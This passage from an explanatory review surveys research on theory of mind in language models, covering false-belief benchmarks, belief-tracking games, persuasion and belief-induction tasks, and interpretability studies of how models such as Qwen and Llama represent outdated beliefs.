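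Kouwenhoven and colleagues trace this to how people use the verb "think". Someone who says "Alex thinks the shop is open" often means that it may be closed, and would otherwise say "Alex knows". Models seem to have learned to associate "thinks" with a mistaken belief, even when the story rules a mistake out. Across the 17 models, larger ones did better on questions about false beliefs but worse on questions about true ones.

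Trott and colleagues found that the word "thinks" made adults, like the models, more likely to attribute a false belief. The size of the effect in adults was well within the range found in models. Adults also find the true-belief versions slightly harder than the false-belief ones, while young children find the false-belief versions harder. The difference in difficulty between the two versions is much larger for models than for adults.

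Reasoning does not clearly solve this problem. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that models with reasoning training depended even more on the wording, but they measured the probability of the next word, which gave the models no chance to reason before answering. Models that could reason first also had trouble. De Haan and colleagues reprint scores on ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded set of Sally-Anne-style stories, where OpenAI's o1-preview got every false-belief question right but only 36 percent of the true-belief ones. For the smaller o3-mini, more reasoning raised the false-belief score from 62.5 to 99.5 percent and lowered the true-belief score from 65.5 to 28.5 percent. In the full o1 model, though, more reasoning improved the true-belief answers.

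### Stories chosen because a model fails them

Ullman worried that any published set of alterations would become training material for the next model. One response is to have a program write new stories on demand. *Explore Theory of Mind* (Sclar and colleagues, 2024) presents such a program, ExploreToM, which also searches for the stories that are hardest for a particular model.

The program builds a story out of simple actions in which someone enters a room, leaves it, moves an object or tells another person something. After each action it updates a record of what every character knows, so it can write questions and work out the answers without human help. Each added action greatly increases the number of possible stories, so the program can't try them all. ExploreToM instead uses A\*, a standard search method that always extends the most promising unfinished candidate. Here a story is promising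 if the model under test already answers questions about it badly and seems likely to keep doing so as actions are added, so the search does not extend easy stories.

On stories found in this way, accuracy fell as low as 9 percent for GPT-4o and 0 percent for Llama-3.1-70B, both models from 2024. Because the search discarded stories that GPT-4o could handle, its score does not mean that it misunderstands nine stories in ten. The results do show that a program could easily find failures, at a time when models did well on the standard stories. Training on ExploreToM's stories raised accuracy on established tests by up to 29 points, which could reflect a better grasp of beliefs or more practice with this type of puzzle.

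Sclar and colleagues attribute part of the failure to poor tracking of events. A model that loses track of where an object went cannot work out where anyone thinks it is. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) proposes giving the model a verified record of what happened at each step, so that any remaining errors are stronger evidence of a failure to reason about beliefs.

### Conversations that people leave and rejoin

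*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) replaces the Sally-Anne plot with small talk among several people, some of whom leave or arrive partway through. In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in a remote village in Ecuador, and Nathaniel joins afterwards. The model receives the whole transcript but has to account for the fact that Nathaniel did not hear the beginning.

Each conversation comes with a set of questions about one piece of information. Some ask what a participant believes about it, some ask for a list of everyone who could answer a question about it, and others ask who has had access to it. The answers range from yes or no to free text. Someone who knows who was present at each point in the conversation should get them all right, so the strictest score, called "All", counts a set only if every answer in it is correct. The graduate students who took the test scored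 87.5 and did about equally well on each type of question. GPT-4, the best model in 2023, scored 12.3.

Among later models, de Haan and colleagues list scores of 11.1 for GPT-4o, 37.9 for DeepSeek R1 and 44.4 for o1-preview, though o3-mini never got above 1.9. In a 2026 rerun, GPT-5.5 reached 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. The models did best when choosing between two statements about a belief and worse when they had to list everyone who knew something.

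Two differences between the rerun and the original make their scores harder to compare. The rerun used only 174 of the 870 sets, picked to keep the same mix of conversations, and chance in the selection could move a score by about 7 points either way. The grading also changed. The original programs matched strings of text and measured how similar an answer was to the expected one, so they could mark a correct answer wrong for its phrasing. In the rerun, a small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, judged the answers. More lenient grading may explain some of the 55-point rise since 2023, but a rise that large is hard to explain by grading alone, especially as reasoning models had already closed part of the gap. The remaining gap to the students is about 20 points, and the students' score comes from the original grading.

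Some of the errors in the rerun are clear. Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel had heard about Ecuador. GPT-5.5 tended to err towards caution, much as GPT-4 had with the faux pas stories, and left people off its lists unless the transcript came close to stating that they knew. In other cases, the answer key may be wrong. In one conversation, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina arrives, announces that she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition, because she wasn't there to hear it. The model answered that Collin believes she does know, since he seems to have taken her for Elena. That is arguably the better account of what Collin believes, but it was marked wrong, and under the "All" rule the model therefore failed the whole set.

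## Acting on what others believe

Most of the tests so far ask a model about a story in which it plays no part. Someone who realises that a friend hasn't heard about a change of plan will normally also think to tell the friend, so psychologists seldom test the two abilities separately. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that a language model may have one without the other. They call predicting what someone else will do "literal theory of mind", and adapting one's own behaviour to that person "functional theory of mind". In their view, most existing tests measure only the literal kind.

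Riemer and colleagues' main example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays the same move in all 100 rounds. A player who notices that the opponent always picks rock should switch to paper and keep winning. A win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. They measure functional ability by regret, the average of r\* − r over all rounds, where r is the player's score in a round and r\* is the score of the best possible reply. Regret is 0 for perfect play and 1 for random play. They also asked each model to predict the opponent's next move and calculated what its regret would have been if it had acted on those predictions.

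| Player | Correct predictions | Actual regret | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| A small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| A simple program that learns from past rounds | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama-2 nearly always predicted the opponent's move correctly, but played only slightly better than at random. The reasoning model played almost perfectly, though its predictions were often wrong. It played worse when the opponent's moves depended on the model's, and its regret rose to 0.91.

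The program in the last row of the table has no notion of a mind and still easily outplayed Llama-2 and Mixtral, so functional success does not prove that a player models anyone's thoughts. Riemer and colleagues accept this, because they use "theory of mind" to describe behaviour, whether or not the player has such a model.

### Mary and the mouldy chips

The gap also appears in stories. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories in which a character is unaware of something important. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary takes it to the supermarket cashier. The first question is whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould. The second is whether she will pay for the chips or report them. For the third, the model is told that she paid and has to judge whether that was reasonable. Guessing would get half the answers right.

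| Model | Awareness (% correct) | Behaviour (% correct) | Judgment (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

A score of 15 percent is much worse than guessing. GPT-4o usually blamed Mary for buying mouldy chips, even though she had no way of knowing about the mould. Asking it to think step by step helped only partly. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger without considering whether the neighbour knew about the snake, and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control.

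Some of the gap may come from the test's design. As in the original faux pas test, the character is unaware in every story, which inflates the score of a model that leans towards answering "no" to the first question. The right answer to the third question is always that the action was reasonable, so a model that tends to call any risky action unreasonable would seem worse at judging conduct than it is.

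Gu and colleagues also tried reminding models of their own answer to the awareness question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores rose to 96.9 percent on behaviour and 84.1 percent on judgment, so most of its errors came from not using an inference it could already make. The same reminder raised GPT-4o's scores to 82.8 percent on behaviour but only 42.2 percent on judgment.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with three small open models. A reminder raised Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour score from 28.9 to 63.2 percent. Giving it example questions and answers about related stories improved its behaviour score similarly, but lowered its judgment score from 26.2 to 14.0 percent. They caution that such gains show a model can do better than its ordinary score, but do not show that it already had all the knowledge it needed.

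### Ask, Tell or Pass

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) made the model a character in the story. The model is player A, B is its teammate, and C and D are their opponents. The players start in a room with several containers. Those in the room see everything that happens there, while those outside learn only who enters or leaves. At the end of each turn, one player has to say what is in a particular container, and a correct answer earns that player's team a point.

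Before the answer, the model makes one move. It can Ask or Tell any player what a container holds, or Pass. The team loses half a point for an Ask or a Tell and nothing for a Pass. Players may lie.

In one scenario, B puts an apple in the bag and leaves the room. D then moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag. B will have to say what is in the bag. If the model passes, B will say "apple" and the team will get nothing. If the model tells B about the ball, B will answer correctly and the team will gain 0.5 points (1 for the answer minus 0.5 for telling), so the right move is Tell. If B had stayed in the room, B would already know about the ball and telling would lose the team half a point, so the right move would be Pass.

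Most of the game's 26 scenario types belong to four tasks. A player who always makes the same plausible move scores 50 percent on each task.

| Task | What the model must work out | Right moves |
|---|---|---|
| Teammate knowledge | whether B is still in the room or has missed a change | Pass or Tell |
| True or false belief | whether B, who has left, is still right about the contents | Pass or Tell |
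| Self-knowledge | whether the model itself may have missed a change | Pass or Ask |
| Teammate or opponent | whether the other player is on its side | Ask or Tell with a teammate; Pass or lie with an opponent |

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 on each scenario ten times, varying the objects and containers. Ten people, recruited through online groups interested in AI alignment, played each scenario once and did well on all four tasks. They were probably more attentive than average, and Ackerman uses their results only to show that the game is clear and playable.

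Many of the models had to reply with only a move and no written reasoning. Ackerman reports that under this condition models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task, while newer ones matched people at modelling others. The detailed scores do not fully fit this summary. GPT-4o, first released in 2024, scored 90 percent on teammate knowledge. Of seven of the more capable models that Ackerman examined closely, only GPT-5.2-chat did well on both tasks about B's beliefs, scoring 98.3 percent on each. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98.3 percent on teammate knowledge but 60 percent on true or false belief.

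A model that simply told B the answer whenever B had left the room would produce nearly the same pattern of scores as Claude. It would always be right on the teammate-knowledge task and would score 50 percent on the other task, where B is always outside. GPT-5.2-chat's scores are therefore much better evidence than Claude's that a model kept track of what B believed.

### What the model itself does not know

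In a typical self-knowledge scenario, C puts an apple in the box, and the model then leaves the room while the others stay. The model will have to say what is in the box. Someone may have swapped the apple, so Ackerman counts asking B as the right move. No model did notably better than chance without written reasoning, and the newest did no better than the oldest. GPT-5.2-chat and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored exactly 50 percent.

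The scoring of this task is open to question. Asking B guarantees the team 0.5 points if B is honest. Passing earns 1 point if the apple is still in the box, so it has the higher expected score whenever the chance of that is above one half. Nothing in the scenario suggests that anyone touched the apple, so a sensible player might well pass.

Ackerman also asked six of the capable models directly whether they knew for certain what the container currently held, which avoids this problem because no points are at stake. They were right 61.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 95 percent when asked whether B knew. When the player outside the room was the model rather than B, the answers were much less likely to reflect the rule that an absent player can miss things. Ackerman notes that children, too, seem to recognise this kind of ignorance in themselves only after the age of five.

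Written reasoning changed the results considerably. With it, the best models came close to perfect scores on all four tasks, and several recent ones reached the human level on self-knowledge. GPT-5, for example, chose to pass in the apple scenario when it had to answer at once. When it could reason first, it wrote that the others had stayed in the room and could have moved things, then asked B. As with the altered false-belief stories, models could often write out a step that they missed when answering immediately.

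### The load test

To test whether models were really tracking beliefs, Ackerman made the scenarios longer in two ways. Some had extra events that didn't change what the players knew or believed. Others had more changes in knowledge or belief. For example, while B is outside, someone moves an object, making B's belief false, and then someone moves it back, making the belief true again. Ackerman compared these with scenarios that had the same number of events but fewer such changes.

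When models answered without written reasoning, extra events had small and inconsistent effects, while extra changes in knowledge or belief lowered scores on some tasks. This would be expected if a model updates a record of who believes what and makes more mistakes as the number of updates grows. If the length of the description were the only problem, extra events should have lowered scores too. The test is not decisive, because moving an object back and forth also gives the model more to remember about the object.

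Models that reasoned in writing showed a similar effect when tracking other players, but not on the self-knowledge task. Ackerman takes this as a hint that they solve that task without relying on such a record.

### Bad planning or a misread mind

A model that makes a wrong move may have correctly judged what the other player believes but failed to work out how to respond. One way to look for the cause is to tell the model the other player's belief or intention and see whether its moves improve.

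Riemer and colleagues told Llama-3 70B exactly which move its opponent would make next in rock-paper-scissors. The model's regret was still 0.24, about three times that of a simple program that had to learn the opponent's habits. At least some of the model's failure therefore came from choosing a reply, and that part is weak evidence about whether it can understand an opponent.

Ackerman's game gave a different result. In a control experiment, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed and kept the same rules and payoffs. The seven capable models' average score rose from 64.3 to 97.4 percent on true or false belief, and from 53.2 to 91.9 percent on self-knowledge. These models could usually pick the right move when told what each player knew or believed, so poor planning does not explain most of their errors. The self-knowledge result is a little less clear,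 because the list also reminded the model that things can happen while it is out of the room.

Six of the seven weakest models still available, however, showed no consistent improvement when given the list, although most of the seven could answer direct questions about beliefs fairly well. For those models the objection holds, and a low score in the game may mostly reflect trouble with strategy.

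In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), players tried to persuade another agent by choosing which facts to reveal. OpenAI's o1-preview did far better than people when it was told the agent's mental states, but worse than people when it had to discover them by asking. A follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), found that the newer o3 also did worse than people in the controlled version when mental states were hidden. But o3 was at least as good as people at persuading human targets. It appealed less to their mental states than it had in the controlled version, so a model can evidently persuade people without working out much about what they think.

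### Making someone believe something

The Sally-Anne test can also be run in reverse. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models a belief to produce and let them arrange the events. In a practice task, Olivia must end up in the conference room believing that a laptop is in the desk drawer when it is really in the filing cabinet. The player cannot just tell her that the laptop is in the drawer. One solution is to put the laptop in the drawer while Olivia watches, send her to the conference room, and then move the laptop to the cabinet.

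The researchers gave six models 600 such tasks, adapted from the ExploreToM program. The tasks combined up to three goals, and some required one character to hold a belief about another character's belief. Forty people did 15 tasks each by dragging pictures of characters and objects around a screen. For each task, the researchers also wrote a matching story in which the goals had already been met, and asked the models what each character believed. The table shows the share of the 440 false-belief tasks that each player got entirely right.

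| Player | Answering questions (%) | Producing the beliefs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10 | under 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 47 |
| People | not tested | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 77 | 80 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering the questions but did worse than three other models at producing the beliefs. It could usually say what everyone believed in a finished story, so much of its difficulty probably came from planning steps that met all the goals at once. GPT-5 did about equally well at both and was the only model to outperform people. In 74 tasks it produced the right beliefs but failed the matching questions. Slater and colleagues cannot explain this, but they suggest that training models to act as agents may make tasks in that format easier.

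People were at a disadvantage in this comparison because the interface was new to them, and they had done unexpectedly badly on an earlier text-only version. They also had an advantage, because the researchers excluded anyone who could not pass two practice tasks. People's scores varied less than GPT-5's between settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception. The characters in all these tasks went wherever the player sent them, which real people would not reliably do.

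Newer models still have trouble when their partners make their own decisions. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) placed teams of AI agents in a simulated house, where each agent had private information and could send only a few messages. On the harder half of the tasks, none of the seven models, which included GPT-5.4 and a Gemini Pro model, completed any task in all three attempts. On average, they correctly answered 45 percent of questions about what their partners knew. In one failure, an agent that knew which cabinet to use told its partners only after they had put the object on the wrong one.

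A program wrote these tasks, working mostly from examples that current models had failed, so the zero is partly due to that selection. Juneja and colleagues checked that agents could finish each task when every agent had all the private information. This rules out simple trouble with moving around the house but not poor planning, because agents also have to plan how to use their few messages. On the easier half, the Gemini models completed tasks more often than they answered the belief questions correctly.

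### One theory for two situations

A chatbot could also choose well in each test by using a separate trick for each. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) say that a theory of mind requires a single model of how beliefs and desires cause behaviour. The model need not be correct or resemble a human one, but it must apply across situations and work in both directions, from thoughts to actions and from actions to thoughts.

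One study tested GPT-4o in two small fictional worlds. In the first, a character called Jason stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has beliefs about the contents and likes at least one of the fruits. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open for every combination of beliefs, tastes and actual contents, 243 in all. Jason should walk to the basket only if he thinks it contains a fruit he likes and the box doesn't. GPT-4o's predictions fitted this rule better than any simpler one, such as always choosing the nearer container.

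The second world is a film festival, with one screening in 5 minutes and another in 90. Action and romance films replace apples and oranges, and waiting replaces walking. Each fruit situation has a counterpart at the festival, so a model with one general theory should make matching predictions. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions in the two worlds was only 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was 0.78 when GPT-4o inferred beliefs from actions, but 0.18 when it inferred desires.

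However, the two worlds are not quite equivalent. Someone who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a mixed box, but someone who dislikes romance can't watch only the action half of an action-romance and might reasonably wait for the later film. Some of the mismatch may therefore be sensible.

This difference does not affect the third test, which compares a model's answers within one world. Suppose a model infers from Jason's choice of the later film that he likes romance. Given that taste and the same beliefs, it should predict that he will choose the later film. GPT-4o's inferences and predictions were not reliably consistent with each other in either world, even when the researchers accepted any inferred belief or desire that would lead the model to predict the observed action. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's social skill does not come from a consistent theory of mind.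 They did not measure how consistent people would be on the same questions.

GPT-4o is now an old model. The researchers tested its May 2024 version in November of that year. They expect other models to perform similarly but leave the question open, and no one appears to have published a rerun on newer models. Results from a different test give reason to be cautious about generalising. In the experiment on probability judgments in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, GPT-4o assigned the correct container a probability of 43 percent in one condition and about 77 percent in others, while GPT-5 was almost perfect in all of them.

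## How a model computes the answer to a false-belief story

Altering a story can show that a model relies on a shortcut, but the answers alone rarely show what the model computed. Researchers can examine the computation directly in an open model, whose files anyone can download. They can record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, and overwrite some of them to see whether the answer changes.

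A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each token has a list of numbers, which each layer adjusts. The layers contain attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 48 layers of 40 heads each, or 1,920 heads. The model predicts the next word from the numbers at the last token of the prompt, so any information it uses from the story has to reach that token first.

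### Reading beliefs from activations

A probe is a simple formula that researchers train to predict a fact from a model's activations. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used probes on Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or misses it. The researchers then added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and recorded each attention head's activations at the last token. If Noor missed the swap, the statement is true, but Noor would think it is false.

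For each head, they trained one probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor would believe it. Both have the form

ŷ = σ(x·W + b)

where x is the head's list of activations, W is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The result, ŷ, is the estimated probability of a "yes". Training adjusts W and b and leaves the language model unchanged.

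Many heads carried information about whether the statement was true. For Noor's view, most probes did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80 percent of the time. Zhu and colleagues describe the all-knowing view as the model's own belief, but the experiment doesn't test whether the model believes anything, so "the facts of the story" is a safer description.

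A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but the model may not use it. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, found an example in one Qwen model, using sentences like "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A probe on the activations at each colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the word described a belief or reality. But when the researchers changed the part of those activations that controlled the answer, questions about Anna's belief and about reality were affected almost equally. Whether the model answered with the believed colour or the real one depended on activations at the end of the question.

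Zhu and colleagues therefore also tried steering, which means pushing activations in a chosen direction while the model runs. They pushed the activations of the most informative heads towards the pattern for "true according to the character, false in fact". Mistral's accuracy rose from 33 to 66 percent on false-belief questions and fell from 95 to 85 percent on true-belief questions. Pushing in a random direction had almost no effect.

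The result was less impressive for a second model, DeepSeek-7B. Its false-belief accuracy rose from 47 to 74 percent, but the share of stories it got right in both versions rose only from 37 to 38 percent. The push may just have made it favour the answer that fits a character with a false belief.

### Copying activations between prompts

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks the answer. For example, Anna believes the cup is blue in one prompt and red in the other. If Steele and colleagues copy one small part of the activations from the red prompt into the blue one, the model answers "red", so that part must have carried the colour.

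Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, designed more revealing pairs of stories and tested them mainly on Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In the first story of one pair, simplified here, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model answers "coffee". In the second story, Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer is "tea".

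The researchers copied the activations at the last token from the tea story into the coffee story, one layer at a time. Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", so by then the name of the drink had reached the last token. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The activations there evidently carried something like "the first drink mentioned", which is tea in the tea story but beer in the coffee story.

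Prakash and colleagues call the process a lookback. While processing the story, the model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. At each drink's token, it stores the labels of the character and container that go with that drink. When Carla and the cup appear in the question, their labels reach the last token, and attention heads match them to the labels stored at the coffee token. This gives the label "second drink", which the model uses to retrieve the word "coffee".

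If the story mentions that Bob can observe Carla, another lookback makes information about Carla's actions available for questions about Bob. The researchers are less sure what this lookback retrieves. In these stories, a character who can't see the other's actions is ignorant rather than mistaken, so the right answer is "unknown". This makes them simpler than the Sally-Anne story, but Prakash and colleagues also found the mechanism with stories from BigToM, the collection that includes Noor's.

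The first two lookbacks would work just as well for a question about who filled which cup, so it was unclear how much of the process was specific to beliefs.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compares three explanations of how models pass false-belief tests. A model might recall the usual plot, use components specialised for beliefs, or use general components that it also uses for other tasks. To tell these apart, the researchers wrote prompts about beliefs, photographs and the programming language Python, all with the same structure.

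| Subject | Outdated version | Up-to-date version | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves before Bob moves it to Juniper Lane | Alice sees Bob move the truck | Where would Alice go to find the truck? |
| Photograph | A photographer takes a picture before the move | A photographer takes a picture after the move | Where does the photograph show the truck? |
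| Python | `b = a.copy()`, then `a[1]` changes from R to S | `b = a`, then `a[1]` changes from R to S | What is `b[1]`? |

In Python, `a.copy()` makes a separate list, which keeps the old value R when the original changes. `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so `b[1]` changes to S as well. The answers are Elm Avenue, Elm Avenue and R in the outdated versions, and Juniper Lane, Juniper Lane and S in the up-to-date ones. Other stories involved dyed hair and a library book.

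To find heads that respond when a belief, photograph or copy no longer matches the world, the researchers needed pairs of prompts with the same right answer, where only one contains such a mismatch. For example, Alice might miss the truck's move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane in the first prompt, and see it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue in the second. The right answer to both is Elm Avenue. If a head signals "outdated" in the first prompt, copying its output into the second should make the model more likely to answer Juniper Lane, the truck's old location in that prompt. As with the beer, that answer is wrong for both prompts, so a head that only carried the words "Elm Avenue" could not produce the effect.

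Sahin and colleagues measured each head's effect with a mediation score:

s = [f\*(c) − f\*(t)] − [f(c) − f(t)]

Here t is the correct answer to the prompt that receives the copied output, and c is the answer expected if the head carries the property in question. The model's logit for an answer, f, is a raw score that the model later converts into a probability, and f\* is the logit after the copying. As an invented example, suppose Elm Avenue (t) has a logit of 12 and Juniper Lane (c) has 8 before the copying, and they have 11 and 10 afterwards. Then s = (10 − 11) − (8 − 12) = 3, a shift towards Juniper Lane even though Elm Avenue still has the higher logit.

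### Two groups of heads

The researchers scored all 1,920 attention heads of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In the belief stories, the heads that responded to a mismatch between belief and reality were mostly in layers 29 to 35. In another set of pairs, the answer changed but the mismatch status did not, and the heads with the largest effects were in layers 36 to 46. The two groups had only five heads in common. The model seems to determine whether Alice's belief is outdated before retrieving a location.

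A third set of pairs changed both things at once. If the two steps are separate, a head's score here should be roughly the sum of its scores in the other two sets. Across all heads, the correlation between this sum and the actual score was 0.98, compared with 0.81 for the mismatch score alone and 0.72 for the answer score alone. When the researchers shuffled the heads within each layer, the correlation never exceeded about 0.45, so the match depends on individual heads, not just on which layers are active. Google's Gemma-2-27B-it also had two groups of heads in the same order, and its correlation was 0.99.

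The same heads responded to a mismatch whether it involved beliefs, photographs or code. Their scores had a correlation of 0.87 between beliefs and code (0.90 with negative scores counted as zero), 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between beliefs and photographs. It is surprising that scores for a belief like Alice's correlated more strongly with those for a Python list than with those for a photograph of the same truck. Most heads have little effect on the answer, so a few dozen probably account for much of these correlations.

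In the belief and photograph stories, however, the outdated location is always mentioned first. A head that signalled "use the first location", much like the labels Prakash and colleagues found, would therefore appear to detect a mismatch. Sahin and colleagues tested this with the Python prompts, where they could move the queried item and add irrelevant lines. The outputs of the mismatch heads closely followed the difference between a copy and a second name (0.85) and only weakly followed position (0.21 at most). Copying a head's output from one program to another also shifted the answer when the correct value was at the same position in both. This is fairly good evidence against the position explanation, though only for code.

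### Steering the mismatch signal

If the three subjects share a signal, a signal taken from one should work in another. Sahin and colleagues used the belief stories to select 22 mismatch heads. For each subject, they calculated the difference in the heads' average output between outdated and up-to-date prompts. They then added that difference to the heads' outputs on prompts about all three subjects. The table gives the resulting shift towards the other answer, as a percentage of the shift produced by the subject's own signal.

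| Signal taken from | Belief prompts (%) | Photograph prompts (%) | Python prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100 | 68 | 36 |
| Photographs | 111 | 100 | 39 |
| Python | 75 | 23 | 100 |

The signal from photographs moved answers about Alice's belief slightly more than the signal from beliefs did, even though the researchers had calculated the belief signal from the test prompts, which should have given it an advantage. Adding the signals to the wrong heads had almost no effect. But the transfer was much weaker in some directions, such as from Python to photographs, so the shared signal is probably only part of what these heads carry.

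A second experiment tested whether the mismatch signal directs the later heads' attention. The researchers measured the signal as the average difference in activations between false-belief and true-belief prompts. They then added it to the last token's activations after layer 41, or subtracted it, at four times its normal strength. Next, they measured the attention of 26 answer-fetching heads in layers 42 to 46, meaning how much each head drew on each earlier token. Subtracting the signal in false-belief stories shifted the heads' attention from the old location to the current one. Adding it in true-belief stories had the opposite effect.

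The model's answers changed much less than its attention. On true-belief stories, accuracy fell from 92.9 to 64.4 percent, a larger drop than any of the control changes caused. On false-belief stories, it fell only from 96.9 to 94.2 percent, about as much as with a random change. Some answer-fetching heads come before layer 42 and may already have fetched the answer by then. Sahin and colleagues also restored the later heads' original search signals while leaving the steering on. This undid 58 percent of the shift between the two answers' logits on true-belief stories and 21 percent on false-belief stories. Redirecting these heads is therefore one way the signal affects the answer, but there must be others.

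### False photographs and the human brain

The psychologist Deborah Zaitchik introduced the photograph stories in 1990 as a task that resembles the false-belief test but doesn't require reasoning about anyone's mind. Someone photographs the marble in the basket, Anne moves the marble to the box, and the child has to say where the marble is in the photograph.

Brain researchers use the same comparison. *Similar Brain Activation during False Belief Tasks in a Large Sample* (Dufour, Redcay and colleagues, 2013) reports brain scans of 493 adults who read or heard both kinds of story. In a belief story, Sarah puts her shoes under her dress, and her sister borrows them and leaves them under the bed. In a photograph-type story, a dam floods a riverbank that Sargent painted decades earlier. In 94 percent of the adults, an area at the right temporo-parietal junction, towards the back of the right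 side of the brain, responded more to the belief stories. Many psychologists take this as a sign that people have brain areas specialised for thinking about minds.

The mismatch heads in Qwen don't single out beliefs in this way, which suggests that the model and people solve the task differently. But psychologists disagree about what the human result means. Arora, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks*, point out that an old photograph isn't false, because it correctly shows how things were. A better comparison is a false sign, such as one that still points to the lake after the ice-cream van has gone to the town hall. In two earlier studies they describe, an area on the left side of the brain responded as strongly to false signs as to false beliefs, while the corresponding area on the right responded more to beliefs.

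*False belief vs. false photographs* (Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta, 2011) offers another explanation for the right side. Photograph stories put a heavy load on working memory, and activity in this area falls as that load rises. The area could therefore respond less to photograph stories without having any special role in thinking about minds.

In *Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit in brain-injured patients*, Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2007) gave 11 patients closely matched false-belief and false-photograph tests that used no language. Patients either had trouble with both tests or managed both. People may therefore also rely partly on shared mechanisms for the two tasks, which would make the contrast with Qwen less sharp than the brain scans suggest.

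The objection about photographs also affects how to interpret the model. A copied Python list, like an old photograph, accurately records an earlier state. The mismatch heads might only make the model report the earlier value instead of the current one. That would produce the correct answer about Alice if the model treated her belief as a record of what she last saw, much like the simple rule some researchers use to explain infants' behaviour. A prompt about a false sign would be a useful further test.

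### Where belief-specific steps could remain

The results are strong evidence that the model doesn't answer false-belief stories purely from recall. A memorised plot about people and hidden objects would not help with a Python list, yet the same heads affect the answer in both cases. Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that the model might still follow a learned template, but the template would have to be abstract enough to cover people, photographs and code.

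They also don't show whether the model has additional components that deal only with beliefs. Such components might act earlier in the prompt, because the researchers copied head outputs only at the last token. Before the model can signal that Alice's belief is outdated, some part of it has to take into account that she didn't see the truck move. Photographs and code don't need this step, because the order of events or a Python command determines what is outdated. Prakash and colleagues found that information about who can see whom affects the answer from much earlier layers. Models also seem to get this step wrong when a story has transparent containers.

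Steele and colleagues (2026) found separate switches for belief and reality at the end of the question. Removing the belief switch from OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on belief questions from 96 percent to zero. But they report in a companion study that models use the same switch for fiction, the past and imagined alternatives, so it may not be specific to beliefs. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI research system that identified "belief heads" in Pythia-1B, a small base model. These heads formed during the initial training on text, at the same time as the abilities they support. The system distinguished beliefs from knowledge of the world, but the heads might also handle what a photograph shows.

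Sahin and colleagues studied only two models, with 14 and 27 billion parameters, and most of the steering results come from the smaller one. Both are open models from 2024 and much weaker than today's best models, whose developers don't give outside researchers the access that patching requires. The stories were simple, with one change of location and no beliefs about beliefs. To study a reasoning model, researchers would also have to follow the computation through all the text the model writes before answering.

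## Giving a chatbot a Big Five questionnaire

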